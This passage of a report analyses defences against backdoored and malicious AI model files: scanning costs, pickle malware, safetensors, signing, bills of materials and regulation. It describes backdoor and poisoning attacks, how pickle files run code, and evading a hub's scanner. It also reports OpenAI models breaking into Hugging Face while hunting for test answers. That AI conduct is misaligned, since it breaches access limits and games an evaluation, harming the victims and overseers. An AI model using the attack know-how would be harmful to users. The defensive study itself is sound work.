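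### Hubs, customers and insurers

Sharing scans among firms would raise the return on scanning more than any plausible improvement in the scanner. Firms that use the same 40 models can share one scan, which costs $51,600. Each firm avoids $17,600 in losses, so three firms together avoid $52,800, slightly more than the scan costs. With 1,000 firms, the avoided losses come to $17.6 million, compared with $51,600 for one shared scan or $51.6 million for separate scans.

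A hub or cloud platform is the obvious place to scan for backdoors. At the invented firm's prices, false alarms alone would cost a hub $4 million if it scanned 100,000 models. Starting with popular models, as Microsoft does with its malware scans, makes economic sense because a backdoor in a model that nobody uses does no harm.

The hub would pay for scanning, while its users would benefit. It might recover the money through subscriptions or by attracting business customers, but it would lose little directly if a user's model turned out to be backdoored.

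With a central scan, one missed backdoor can also affect many firms. Anderson and Moore mention that airlines may skip screening luggage transferred from carriers they believe to be careful. Firms could likewise rely on a hub's scan and skip their own, and an attacker who had tested a model against the hub's scanner before uploading it would then reach all of them.

A customer's demands can make scanning worthwhile even when the risk of a backdoor stays the same. Scanning leaves the invented firm $34,000 a year worse off. If a customer refuses to sign without a scan, and the contract would bring in more than that in annual profit, the firm should scan. For a firm that sells to large companies, this is a far more likely reason to act than a backdoor expected once in 250 years. It also fits the UK survey in which just under half of security providers mentioned contracts as a reason clients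 bought their services.

The customer needs to specify what kind of scan it wants. Suppose a cheap test costs $10,000 and finds only 20% of backdoors. It avoids $4,000 in losses, so it costs the firm $6,000 overall instead of $34,000. If the contract only asks for "a backdoor scan", the firm will choose the cheap test.

An insurance discount would not be enough to make scanning pay for the invented firm. If the insurer covers the firm's full loss, scanning reduces expected claims by $17,600 a year. The insurer could offer a discount of up to about that amount without losing money, but the firm would still be $34,000 short. A discount works only where scanning already nearly pays for itself. An insurer could also refuse to cover firms that do not scan, if those firms valued the policy enough to comply.

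Insurers would also find the policy hard to price. They can normally value risks from the claims they accumulate, which is one reason Anderson and Moore see promise in insurers, but with no confirmed attacks there are no claims to use.

The larger problem is that many customers could claim at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers like the invented firm, each with a 0.4% chance of a $5 million loss in a year, would expect to pay $20 million a year. If the customers use different models, the insurer will usually have a few claims, and the chance of more than ten is about 0.3%. If they all use the same 40 models, it will pay nothing in most years, but there is a 0.4% chance that every customer claims and the bill is $5 billion. The average is the same in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $5 billion bill. Anderson and Moore give this kind of correlation as a reason insurers avoid some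 cyber risks altogether and cover for others is expensive.

### When the average is a poor guide

The strongest objection to these calculations is that they consider only the average loss. A $5 million loss would put a small company out of business but barely affect a large bank, yet the calculations treat both alike. Gordon and Loeb accept this objection. They assume that firms care only about the average loss, and say that their model is not meant for cases where the loss could be catastrophic.

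Economists often allow for this by valuing each outcome by the logarithm of the money a firm has left, so that a given loss counts for more as the firm approaches ruin. On this basis, a firm with $6 million would pay up to nearly $38,000 a year for the scan, which is about twice the scan's average benefit but less than its $51,600 cost. A firm with $5.2 million should pay the full cost, because an attack would leave it with only $200,000.

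Caution can justify scanning if a single backdoor could bankrupt the firm. The argument is weaker for most other firms, and taken too far, it could justify spending to prevent any disaster a firm can imagine. It also depends on the scanner catching the severe cases, and the attackers most able to cause a catastrophe are probably also the most able to evade a published detector.

The argument is better suited to a government or a large hub, which has to consider what happens if thousands of organisations run the same backdoored model. Those organisations would all suffer losses at once, when help and replacement models were scarce, and no single firm includes that in its calculation.

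A firm worried about a severe loss can also make the loss smaller, for example by running the model in an isolated environment, limiting which files it can reach and requiring a person to approve payments. Lee argues that separating the developers' environment from the rest of the network reduces more risk per dollar than monitoring AI tools does. Zentera works in that field, so Lee's ranking is hardly neutral, but the arithmetic gives it some support. If such limits cut the invented firm's loss from $5 million to $1 million, they would save $16,000 a year on backdoors alone, almost as much as the scan would. They would also limit the damage from stolen passwords, infected packages and accidental errors by the model. Adding the scan to these limits would avoid only another $3,520 a year.

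## Malware scanning of model files

Hugging Face scans every file on its hub for malware whenever a user uploads a change, according to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*. No hub appears to scan model weights for learned backdoors in this way, although malware and backdoors reach a firm through the same download. Firms that use the hub have the same staff and budgets in both cases, so the spread of file scanning is a useful clue to what weight-level scanning lacks.

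### How loading a model can run code

Most AI developers work in Python, and pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python follows when someone loads the file. Most of these instructions only create numbers, lists and so on. Others import a Python function and run it, because some complicated objects can't be rebuilt any other way. An attacker can use the same instructions to run their own code.

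Weights are only numbers, so they don't need this flexibility. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format that contains only a short header, which lists the name and type of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. A safetensors file contains no instructions, so loading it can't run an attacker's code. The format doesn't protect against learned backdoors, because those are stored in the weights.

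File scanners check the pickle files that people still share. They read a file's instructions without running them to see which functions it would import. Some scanners flag only functions on a list of dangerous ones and miss dangerous functions that aren't listed. Others flag every function that isn't on a list of safe ones, which causes many false alarms. A restricted loader also uses a list of safe functions, but it blocks the file from loading instead of giving a warning.

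### Who acted first

Security researchers have publicised the dangers of pickle since 2011, as Kellas, Li and colleagues note in *PickleBall* (2025). In March 2021 the security company Trail of Bits applied the warning to AI in *Never a dill moment*, which includes a demonstration model that could send a user's files to a remote server when loaded. The company had already told the maintainers of PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, about the risk. The maintainers said they would consider adding warnings but left users to decide whom to trust. This early demonstration changed very little.

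Hugging Face used safetensors to address a known danger without waiting for an attack on its users. Its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the risk was acceptable when machine learning was young, but not once sharing models had become central to the field. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reports that two consultants reviewed the code between 20 and 24 March 2023. They found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, and Hugging Face and its partners then planned to make safetensors their default. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* also reports that loading is around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, which gave even developers who never thought about security a good reason to switch.

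Hugging Face also began to scan the pickle files it already had. It had an internal tool similar to Picklescan, a scanner started by the developer Matthieu Maitre. Hugging Face joined the Picklescan project in partnership with Microsoft. In January 2024, the security company Protect AI said it had found 3,354 unsafe models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's scanner had missed about 1,350 of them, according to Dark Reading's *To Spot Attacks Through AI Models, Companies Need Visibility*.

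The best-known report of malicious models, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, came out a month later. The software company JFrog counted about 100 models with harmful payloads. The "backdoor" in the title was ordinary malware that opened a remote connection. Researchers and bug hunters had apparently made most of the payloads JFrog saw, but at least two models tried to connect to real outside servers. Hugging Face blocked another model from one of the same accounts after users complained that it was dangerous. JFrog connected a decoy computer to one attacker's server, but nobody sent it a command before the connection dropped a day later.

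The hub was already scanning model files when this report came out, so the report can't be the reason scanning began. It may have encouraged the improvements that followed. The hub added Protect AI's scanner in October 2024 and JFrog's in March 2025.

PyTorch acted more slowly. It had offered a restricted loader as an option since late 2022, and in November 2024 it made this the default in its development builds, ahead of version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by the developer mikaylagawarecki, cited a recent attack in which an intern at ByteDance had put malicious code into saved models to disrupt the company's training runs. This is the clearest case of a real attack preceding a new control. But PyTorch had been warning users about the change since version 2.4, so the attack may only have reinforced a decision it had already made.

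In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan had not flagged. The company thought they looked more like tests of a new technique than part of a campaign. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to catch files of the same kind.

There is little public evidence that customers demanded any of these steps. Customers may have had more influence on Microsoft's use of HiddenLayer's scanner, because buyers expect somebody to have checked the contents of a curated catalogue. Protect AI has published a guide to securing models that customers import into Amazon Bedrock, a platform for running AI models.

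### How much pickle is left

Hugging Face told ReversingLabs that it could ban pickle, ignore the problem or look for a compromise. A ban would have been very disruptive. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. About 21% had no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The 2.1 billion figure overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, which Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library loads in preference to the pickle file. The other 400 million or so better indicate how often people had no safe option.

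*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in only 9.3%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 44.9% found by Kellas and colleagues, who included older repositories and identified formats only by file extension. Together, though, the two figures suggest that developers choose pickle less often for new models while old pickle files stay in use.

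Defaults probably did more than persuasion to spread safetensors. Hugging Face built a tool that converts a model and sends its owner a proposal to add the safe copy. For *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) collected more than 43,000 of these proposals and traced the history of 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still receiving updates in 2024. Many of the conversions to safetensors came from the tool, yet most developers ignored its proposals. Some may have abandoned their models, but the response was still poor given that owners only had to accept the proposal. By April 2026 safetensors was the hub's default format, so developers uploading a new model no longer had to decide whether to use it.

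PyTorch's restricted loader is on by default, but some people have to turn it off to load their models. Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories against the loader's list of safe functions, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would block. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, disabled the loader so that their models would keep working. According to a bug report filed with Debian in 2026, a malicious file could also get past the loader in PyTorch versions before 2.10.

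### How many alarms are real

Estimates of the number of malicious models vary enormously, mainly because they use different definitions of "malicious". *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites two academic scanners, MalHug and ModelTracer, which looked for models that were actually malicious. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags any file that could run code, whatever the code is for.

| Scanner | Count reported by | Checked | Flagged | Rate |
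|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | *ShadowPickle* (2026) | More than 700,000 models | 91 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| ModelTracer | *ShadowPickle* | 12,793 models | 14 | About 1 in 900 |
| JFrog | Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* | More than 1 million models | 400 | About 1 in 2,500 |
| Guardian | Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | About 1 in 27 |

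The academic counts are the best guide to how common malicious files are, although even they may include researchers' harmless demonstrations. They are still far more informative than the record for learned backdoors, which contains no confirmed malicious case.

Malicious files are rare enough to cause the same false-alarm problem as backdoors. JFrog (2025) examined all the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. At least 28,000 more were labelled "suspicious", which JFrog said led users to ignore the label. JFrog was launching a rival scanner that it advertised as more accurate, so it had an interest in reporting a high false-alarm rate.

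But academic research has found similar results. Qin and colleagues found scan results from the hub for 8,859 pickle files in their sample of popular new repositories. The hub had labelled 5,840 of these "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the researchers counted all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. Malware is probably least common in popular repositories, so false alarms might make up a smaller share of "unsafe" labels elsewhere. The researchers then ran Picklescan on 706 benign models, most of which had no result on the hub, and it wrongly flagged 177, or 25%.

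This false positive rate is worse than the 21% that Microsoft's small test of its backdoor scanner could not rule out. Hugging Face scanned everything anyway, so a high false positive rate does not by itself stop a hub from adopting a scanner. False positives matter less when the hub only attaches a warning and still lets people download the file.

The free alternatives are not obviously better. McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center in February 2025, recommended that organisations scan every model before deployment, starting with ModelScan and also looking closely at Trail of Bits' Fickling. In tests by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan flagged few benign models but could not scan about 30% of the files, while Fickling flagged more than 99% of the benign models. Their own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 benign models and caught all 92 malicious ones. They built the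 benchmark themselves and included an attack they had discovered, so DITTO may do less well in other people's tests. The results still suggest that scanners can become much more accurate.

### What the security companies sell

Large security companies have entered this market by buying smaller companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI. Both smaller companies sold tools for testing and protecting AI systems.

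Cisco has since worked with Hugging Face to extend ClamAV, Cisco's free antivirus program, to model files. ClamAV can now detect dangerous code in common pickle-based formats in milliseconds. Hugging Face also works with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against a large malware database. Carreira and Quintero announced in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that VirusTotal would continuously scan more than 2.2 million public model and data repositories on Hugging Face.

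The security companies show their scan results to everyone on the hub for free and charge for blocking threats. Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025, but only paying customers could have threats blocked automatically. JFrog sells a service that stops a firm's staff from downloading models it considers high-risk. The free results are presumably good advertising, which helps explain why a hub can offer several commercial scanners at once.

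Both companies also say that they detect backdoors, but they mean architectural backdoors rather than learned ones. An architectural backdoor is an extra component built into the model's structure that changes the output when the input contains the trigger. The file describes the model's structure, so a scanner can look for suspicious components without working out what the weights have learned. JFrog lists architectural backdoors among the threats in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models. Protect AI's scanner covers them in ONNX and has added coverage for TensorFlow, Google's toolkit.

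A learned backdoor leaves the model's structure unchanged. Neither Cisco nor HiddenLayer gives a detection rate for learned backdoors. Cisco describes ClamAV's new feature only as a check for malicious code, and Dark Reading describes HiddenLayer's scanner in similar terms. No commercial weight-level scanner seems to have published test results.

This gap in the market is understandable, because a company selling file scans can show customers real malicious models and the code inside them, while a company selling weight-level scans could show only models that researchers had backdoored.

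### After the July 2026 break-in

OpenAI's models were looking for answers to a test of their hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company traced the intrusion to a malicious dataset and reported what it had done about it:

- closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing and rebuilt the affected machines
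- replaced stolen passwords and access keys
- tightened the rules on what can run on its computing clusters
- improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes

None of these measures involves scanning model files, which is reasonable because the attack didn't involve a model file and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. If an intruder replaced a popular model's weights, a signature from the developer would be more useful than a file scan.

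Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Within two weeks, a group of security chiefs had published the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of their peers had reviewed. This is good evidence that security chiefs were paying attention, but not that their firms changed how they check models. OpenAI promised stricter controls on its own testing and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets defenders use its models.

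The year's attacks on software packages and developers' tools seem to have had even less effect on model scanning. Many of them do not involve a model file. AI Shield Daily (2026), a security blog, described a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face in May that relied on people running a file by hand instead of loading a model the normal way. The blog advised training developers to notice unusual instructions, which is sensible because a better pickle scanner would not have helped much.

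One related default did change in 2026, when PyTorch 2.11 began asking users for confirmation before running code from a repository that isn't on their trusted list. Earlier versions could run the code after only a warning. There is no sign that a particular attack prompted the change.

### Why file scanning spread

One explanation for the adoption of file scanning is that it resembles antivirus software, it costs little, it gives clear results, and a hub can turn it on for everyone. Three of these four reasons are well supported.

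Scanning model files for malware resembles antivirus scanning. Cisco could add model files to a program that many organisations already ran, and VirusTotal could compare them with known malware. Security staff did not have to learn a new discipline, because malicious code in a model file does the same sort of damage as malicious code anywhere else.

Speed also matters, because a hub could hardly offer everyone a scanner as slow as BAIT, however well it worked. ClamAV checks a model file in milliseconds without running the model.

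The argument about clear verdicts is much weaker. The hub labelled a third of the files in the sample by Qin and colleagues "caution", which gives a data scientist almost no information, and most "unsafe" labels were wrong. With file scanning, however, an analyst can extract the code from a flagged file and read it to decide whether it is malicious, as JFrog did when it reviewed the hub's alarms. When a weight-level scan gives a model a high score, there may be nothing comparable to read unless the scan has also recovered a working trigger.

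Malware scanning was probably adopted mainly because a hub can act for all its users. Few of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed would have looked for a pickle scanner, but any who used Hugging Face would have seen its warnings. PyTorch's new default also protects people who have never heard of it. Most individual developers did not act when protection required something of them, even if they only had to accept a conversion that someone else had prepared.

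The explanation leaves out two other advantages. First, researchers had real malicious files to study, so they could find what their scanners missed and fix it within weeks, as Hugging Face did after the ReversingLabs report. Second, safetensors made new models faster to load and removed the problem from them instead of detecting it, but no file format can remove a learned backdoor.

Despite these advantages, file scanning took years to catch on. More than three and a half years passed between the Trail of Bits demonstration and PyTorch's change of default. Adoption is also less complete than the hub's coverage suggests, because Hugging Face generally warns about a file rather than blocking it. File scanning is routine at a firm only if the firm acts on those warnings, and nobody has measured how many firms do.

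## Model signing and bills of materials

A digital signature from a model's maker can expose swapped weights that a malware scanner would miss. Checking a signature is quick and takes no knowledge of machine learning, yet signing has spread much less than malware scanning. One reason is that signing only helps if the maker signs the model and somebody else checks the signature.

### How signing works

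A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different hash. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Comparing the altered file's hash with the original's would reveal that edit as reliably as it would reveal the replacement of the whole model.

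A model is usually a folder of files, so signing one file is not enough. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which brings companies together to secure open-source software, published a standard for signing the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. In practice it works like this:

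1. The maker calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary.
2. The maker puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. The maker signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
4. The maker publishes the signature alongside the model.
5. The user downloads both and checks that the signature on the manifest belongs to the expected maker.
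6. The user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and loads the model only if they all match.

Model makers have to keep their private signing keys safe, because a thief could use one to sign as its owner. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, removes most of that work. The maker logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to that account. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log called Rekor, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files.

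Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model to check it added less than 0.1% to delivery time when done during the download, but up to 53% when done in a separate pass afterwards. A 140-gigabyte model in the study took 40.7 minutes to download, and 0.1% of that is about 2.4 seconds.

### A swapped file and a signed backdoor

Suppose an attacker breaks into the hub and replaces one of a signed model's weight files with a backdoored version. The user's tool hashes the file, finds that the hash differs from the one in the manifest, and reports a failure. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the maker's signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the altered manifest with another key, but that signature would identify someone other than the maker.

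This last protection works only if the user tells the tool whose signature to expect. The PoisonGPT researchers uploaded their altered model under an account name that differed from the real developer's by one letter. A lookalike account like this can validly sign a model in its own name. Google (2023) argued that signing would make such attacks detectable, because a tampered model would either fail the check or lead back to the attacker. Tracing the attacker is useful, but a careless user may already have run the model by then.

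If someone gets poisoned documents into the maker's training data, the maker can unknowingly train a backdoored model and sign its weights. Every hash will match and verification will succeed, because the user has exactly the model that the maker published. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, but poisoned web text can introduce a backdoor even when that assumption holds, because the attacker doesn't have to break in.

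### Compressed copies

Many people run a compressed version of a model, often in a format called GGUF, instead of the files that the maker signed. Someone other than the maker usually produces this version. If that person adds a backdoor and signs the result, their signature is also valid.

A user could check a compressed model against its original by compressing the original again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained suitable files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression in a controlled way. For 148, the original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, but the software and compiler settings were not fully recorded. Those settings affect how the computer rounds numbers, so two honest people can compress the same model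 and get different files.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could reproduce one. After working out two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact compression used for each block of weights, they reproduced seven of the eight on a standard PC processor. Publishers could easily record both details. Outsiders can already rebuild exactly over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, though reaching that level took a decade of work.

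An exact match proves that the compression was honest. It would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original weights.

### What a bill of materials lists

A bill of materials for ordinary software is a machine-readable list of its components, their versions and their licences. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two widely adopted formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP, a software-security organisation.

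The CycloneDX and SPDX bill-of-materials formats both now have fields for AI. CycloneDX can hold a model's task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX has separate fields for models, including training settings and safety assessments, and for datasets, including how the data was collected and what biases it has. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners issued guidance on bills of materials for AI. According to Mondaq's *AI Bills Of Materials (AI-BOMs) And Model Provenance*, the guidance also covers the software and outside services on which a system depends.

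In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Because the researchers generated the bills themselves, the study measures how much information a bill could contain, not how many model makers provide one.

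The table gives the share of bills with each field, and what a user could confirm independently.

| Field | Share of bills | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% | Whether they match the hub's page |
| Licence | 73% | The terms, but not whether the publisher had the right to offer them |
| Training datasets | 39% | Whether the named data exists, but not whether the list is true or complete |
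| Training settings | 25% | Very little without access to the training run |
| Technical limitations | 17% | Some of them, by testing the model |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% | Some of it, by repeating the tests |

Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. Some fields, such as intended use, were empty in every bill, probably because of a limit of the tool, since many Hugging Face pages do discuss intended use.

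Training data matters most for backdoors and is among the hardest things to verify. A maker who doesn't know that a dataset is poisoned would still list it, and a dishonest maker could leave it out. Sharif, in a draft proposal for an internet standard, points out that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's history without cryptographic verification. OpenSSF plans to let makers include such details in the signed file, which would prove who made the claims but not that they are true.

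Users can sometimes check a model's lineage from its weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free tool that compares two models and assesses whether they share an origin. The tool could expose a publisher who falsely claims to have trained a model from scratch. It could also help a firm find models related to one that turns out to have a backdoor, but it does not detect backdoors itself.

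### What SLSA adds

A signature shows who published a model but not how they made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording and protecting the build process. At its lowest level, the producer publishes a record of how it built the software. At higher levels, a build service signs the record and prevents even the developers from altering it.

For a model, the build process is training, and the SLSA record could name the code, the data, the starting model and the system that ran the job. If an employee swapped the weights after training but before the company signed them, the company's signature would still be valid. A SLSA record made by the training system would contain the hash of the original weights, so a user who checked the weights against it would notice the difference.

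SLSA doesn't show whether the training data was clean. An outsider also can't check the record by retraining the model, because two identical runs can produce different weights. Business Today's *AI’s Weakest Link* argues that frameworks like SLSA therefore move trust from the model to whoever vouches for it. That description is fair, but the move can be worthwhile, because a well-protected training system that signs its own records is harder to corrupt than a folder that dozens of employees can access.

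### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large publishers. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In a separate security paper, NVIDIA wrote only that it had started signing and eventually aimed for complete coverage, so coverage may have been incomplete at the time. The signed models include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that this copy came from NVIDIA, but does not show that Meta released those exact weights.

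IBM signs every released version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. But IBM still labels model signing "experimental" in its instructions to users.

Google helped develop the standard and tried it on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signed each model when someone uploaded it, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Like malware scanning on Hugging Face, this required no extra work from publishers. However, an attacker who took over a publisher's account would also get a valid signature. OpenSSF was still calling the work an experiment in July 2025, and it is unclear whether Kaggle has since made signing a standard part of uploading.

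Hugging Face hosts signed models such as IBM's but does not require signatures. There seems to be no published count of its signed models. The nearest figure is an old one for signed commits, which *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found in 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). A signed commit identifies the person who changed a repository, but it is not a signature on the finished model. If NVIDIA completes its purchase of Hugging Face and applies its own catalogue's policy there, the number of signed models could rise quickly.

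Model signing has progressed further than signature checking. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically but leaves users to verify the signature themselves. The procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is to find a 64-character identifier, extract a version tag from a configuration file, download the model, signature and certificate separately, and run a command. A security specialist could automate these steps.

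Large firms often run their software on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. They can already set it to refuse unsigned software packages before a program starts. But the program usually downloads the model after it starts, from a hub or storage. Kliukovkin reports that enforcing model signatures at that point "remains manual". Red Hat sells a tool that checks signatures for programs an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin has proposed building a check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

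There is no public example of an organisation that refuses every unsigned model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends blocking unsigned models. Microsoft and NVIDIA instead recommend recording the missing signature as an open risk. Their advice is more realistic for now, since a firm that blocked unsigned models would probably lose access to most of Hugging Face.

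Signing is a clear case of the waiting problem Anderson and Moore described. Users can't check a model's signature until its maker signs it, but makers gain little from signing while nobody checks. NVIDIA could overcome this problem more easily than most because it publishes models, runs a catalogue and supplies the software customers use to run them.

### SolarWinds and the US attestation rules

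The US government has already tried to make suppliers document the security of ordinary software. It acted after an attack on SolarWinds, whose products many agencies used to manage their networks. Investigators discovered in December 2020 that attackers had inserted malicious code into an update while SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds signed and distributed the update, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

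Customers who checked the signature on the compromised SolarWinds software would have found it valid. An accurate bill of materials would not have helped either, because the attackers had hidden their code inside one of the company's own components. Of the controls described here, protecting the build process most directly addresses what went wrong.

President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 pushed agencies and their suppliers to invest in signing, provenance and bills of materials, according to Help Net Security's *Why SBOMs, signing, and provenance still don't tell you* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then told agencies to collect a self-attestation form from their software suppliers before using certain software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). A supplier could sign the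 form in good faith without knowing that attackers were inside its build system.

The process was in place across the government in 2024, about three years after the order, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB then withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026.

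Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still ask for the form if a risk assessment supports it, and they have more discretion over bills of materials, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). For cloud platforms, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) suggests a contract term requiring the supplier to provide a bill of materials on request, so a supplier could comply for years without being asked for one.

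Some in the industry didn't find the form a burden. Writing for SAFECode, an industry body, Lipner says in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any supplier with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard. If so, the form placed little burden on good suppliers, but it can't have changed much about how they worked. Most of the benefit would have had to come from weaker suppliers, whose claims about their own security are the least reliable.

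The mandate got suppliers to produce documents, but there is little public evidence that agencies rejected software because of them. Erfan and colleagues report that research on software bills of materials has found problems with producing and using them, including poor tools and incomplete contents. The number of bills produced is therefore a poor measure of how many are useful.

A better way to judge bills of materials is by whether someone can look up an answer in them. Suppose researchers discovered that attackers had poisoned a public dataset, and a firm wanted to know which of its models were trained on it. Erfan and colleagues generated 97,940 bills, and 61% of them named no dataset. A fine-tuned model's bill might also list only the data from its last round of training, not the data used to train its parent model. The firm would have to ask the models' makers, some of whom would not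 know.

### Starting with provenance

Even so, there is a good case for checking provenance first. The invented firm from the cost calculation brings in 40 models a year and expects to lose $20,000 a year to backdoors. If half of those backdoors enter after the maker has signed, and makers sign all 40 models, checking signatures would avoid $10,000 in losses a year, or $250 a model. An automated check should cost far less than that, whereas the backdoor scan cost the firm more than it saved. But if makers signed only four of the models, checking would avoid just $1,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of setting it up.

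Signature checks are also precise. Most alarms from a weight-level scan may be false, but a failed hash comparison always means that something has changed, though the change may be harmless. IBM, for example, tells users to leave two sets of housekeeping files out of the check because extra files could make it fail. A firm can identify the file that differs and download it again, which is much easier than investigating a suspicious scan score.

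The main objection is that documents can take the place of inspection. An opinion article in Help Net Security accepts a signature as a reasonable first filter but calls it "a dangerous final decision". A manager can show an auditor a signed model and a complete bill of materials without knowing whether the maker unwittingly signed a model with a backdoor. The placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face show how easily a documentation requirement can be met without giving useful information. The risk is greatest when a contract requires only the documents.

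For learned backdoors, this objection is weaker than it sounds, at least in 2026, because there is little sign that firms run any weight-level scans for provenance checks to displace. It will matter more once a reliable scanner exists and a firm has to choose where to spend its money.

Signatures could also make that scanner cheaper to use by helping firms share the cost of a scan. A shared result is only useful to a firm that can confirm it has the same model, which it can do in seconds by comparing hashes. If the hashes don't match, as with a compressed copy downloaded from somebody else, the firm can't rely on a clean scan of the original.

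## What laws and government buyers require

None of the main AI laws and security standards requires firms to scan a model's weights for learned backdoors. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it names model poisoning and will require some firms to take measures against it from December 2027. The others are voluntary, cover software in general, or apply only to defence suppliers and companies that train very large models.

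### Poisoning in the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score exams, assess credit or sort job applications. Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it to use under their own name. A firm that only uses somebody else's system is a deployer and has lighter duties.

The cybersecurity duty in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Article 15 describes model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components used in training. That description fits a backdoored open-weight model that a firm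 then fine-tunes well.

Article 15 doesn't use the word "backdoor" or set any test, detection rate or limit on false alarms. Given the scanners available in 2026, a provider could make a good case that scanning is not appropriate for its system.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also might not cover a developer that plants a backdoor in its own model. The sensible reading is that it does, because the firm that downloads the model never authorised the backdoor. But a lawyer could argue that the developer was entitled to train its own model however it liked.

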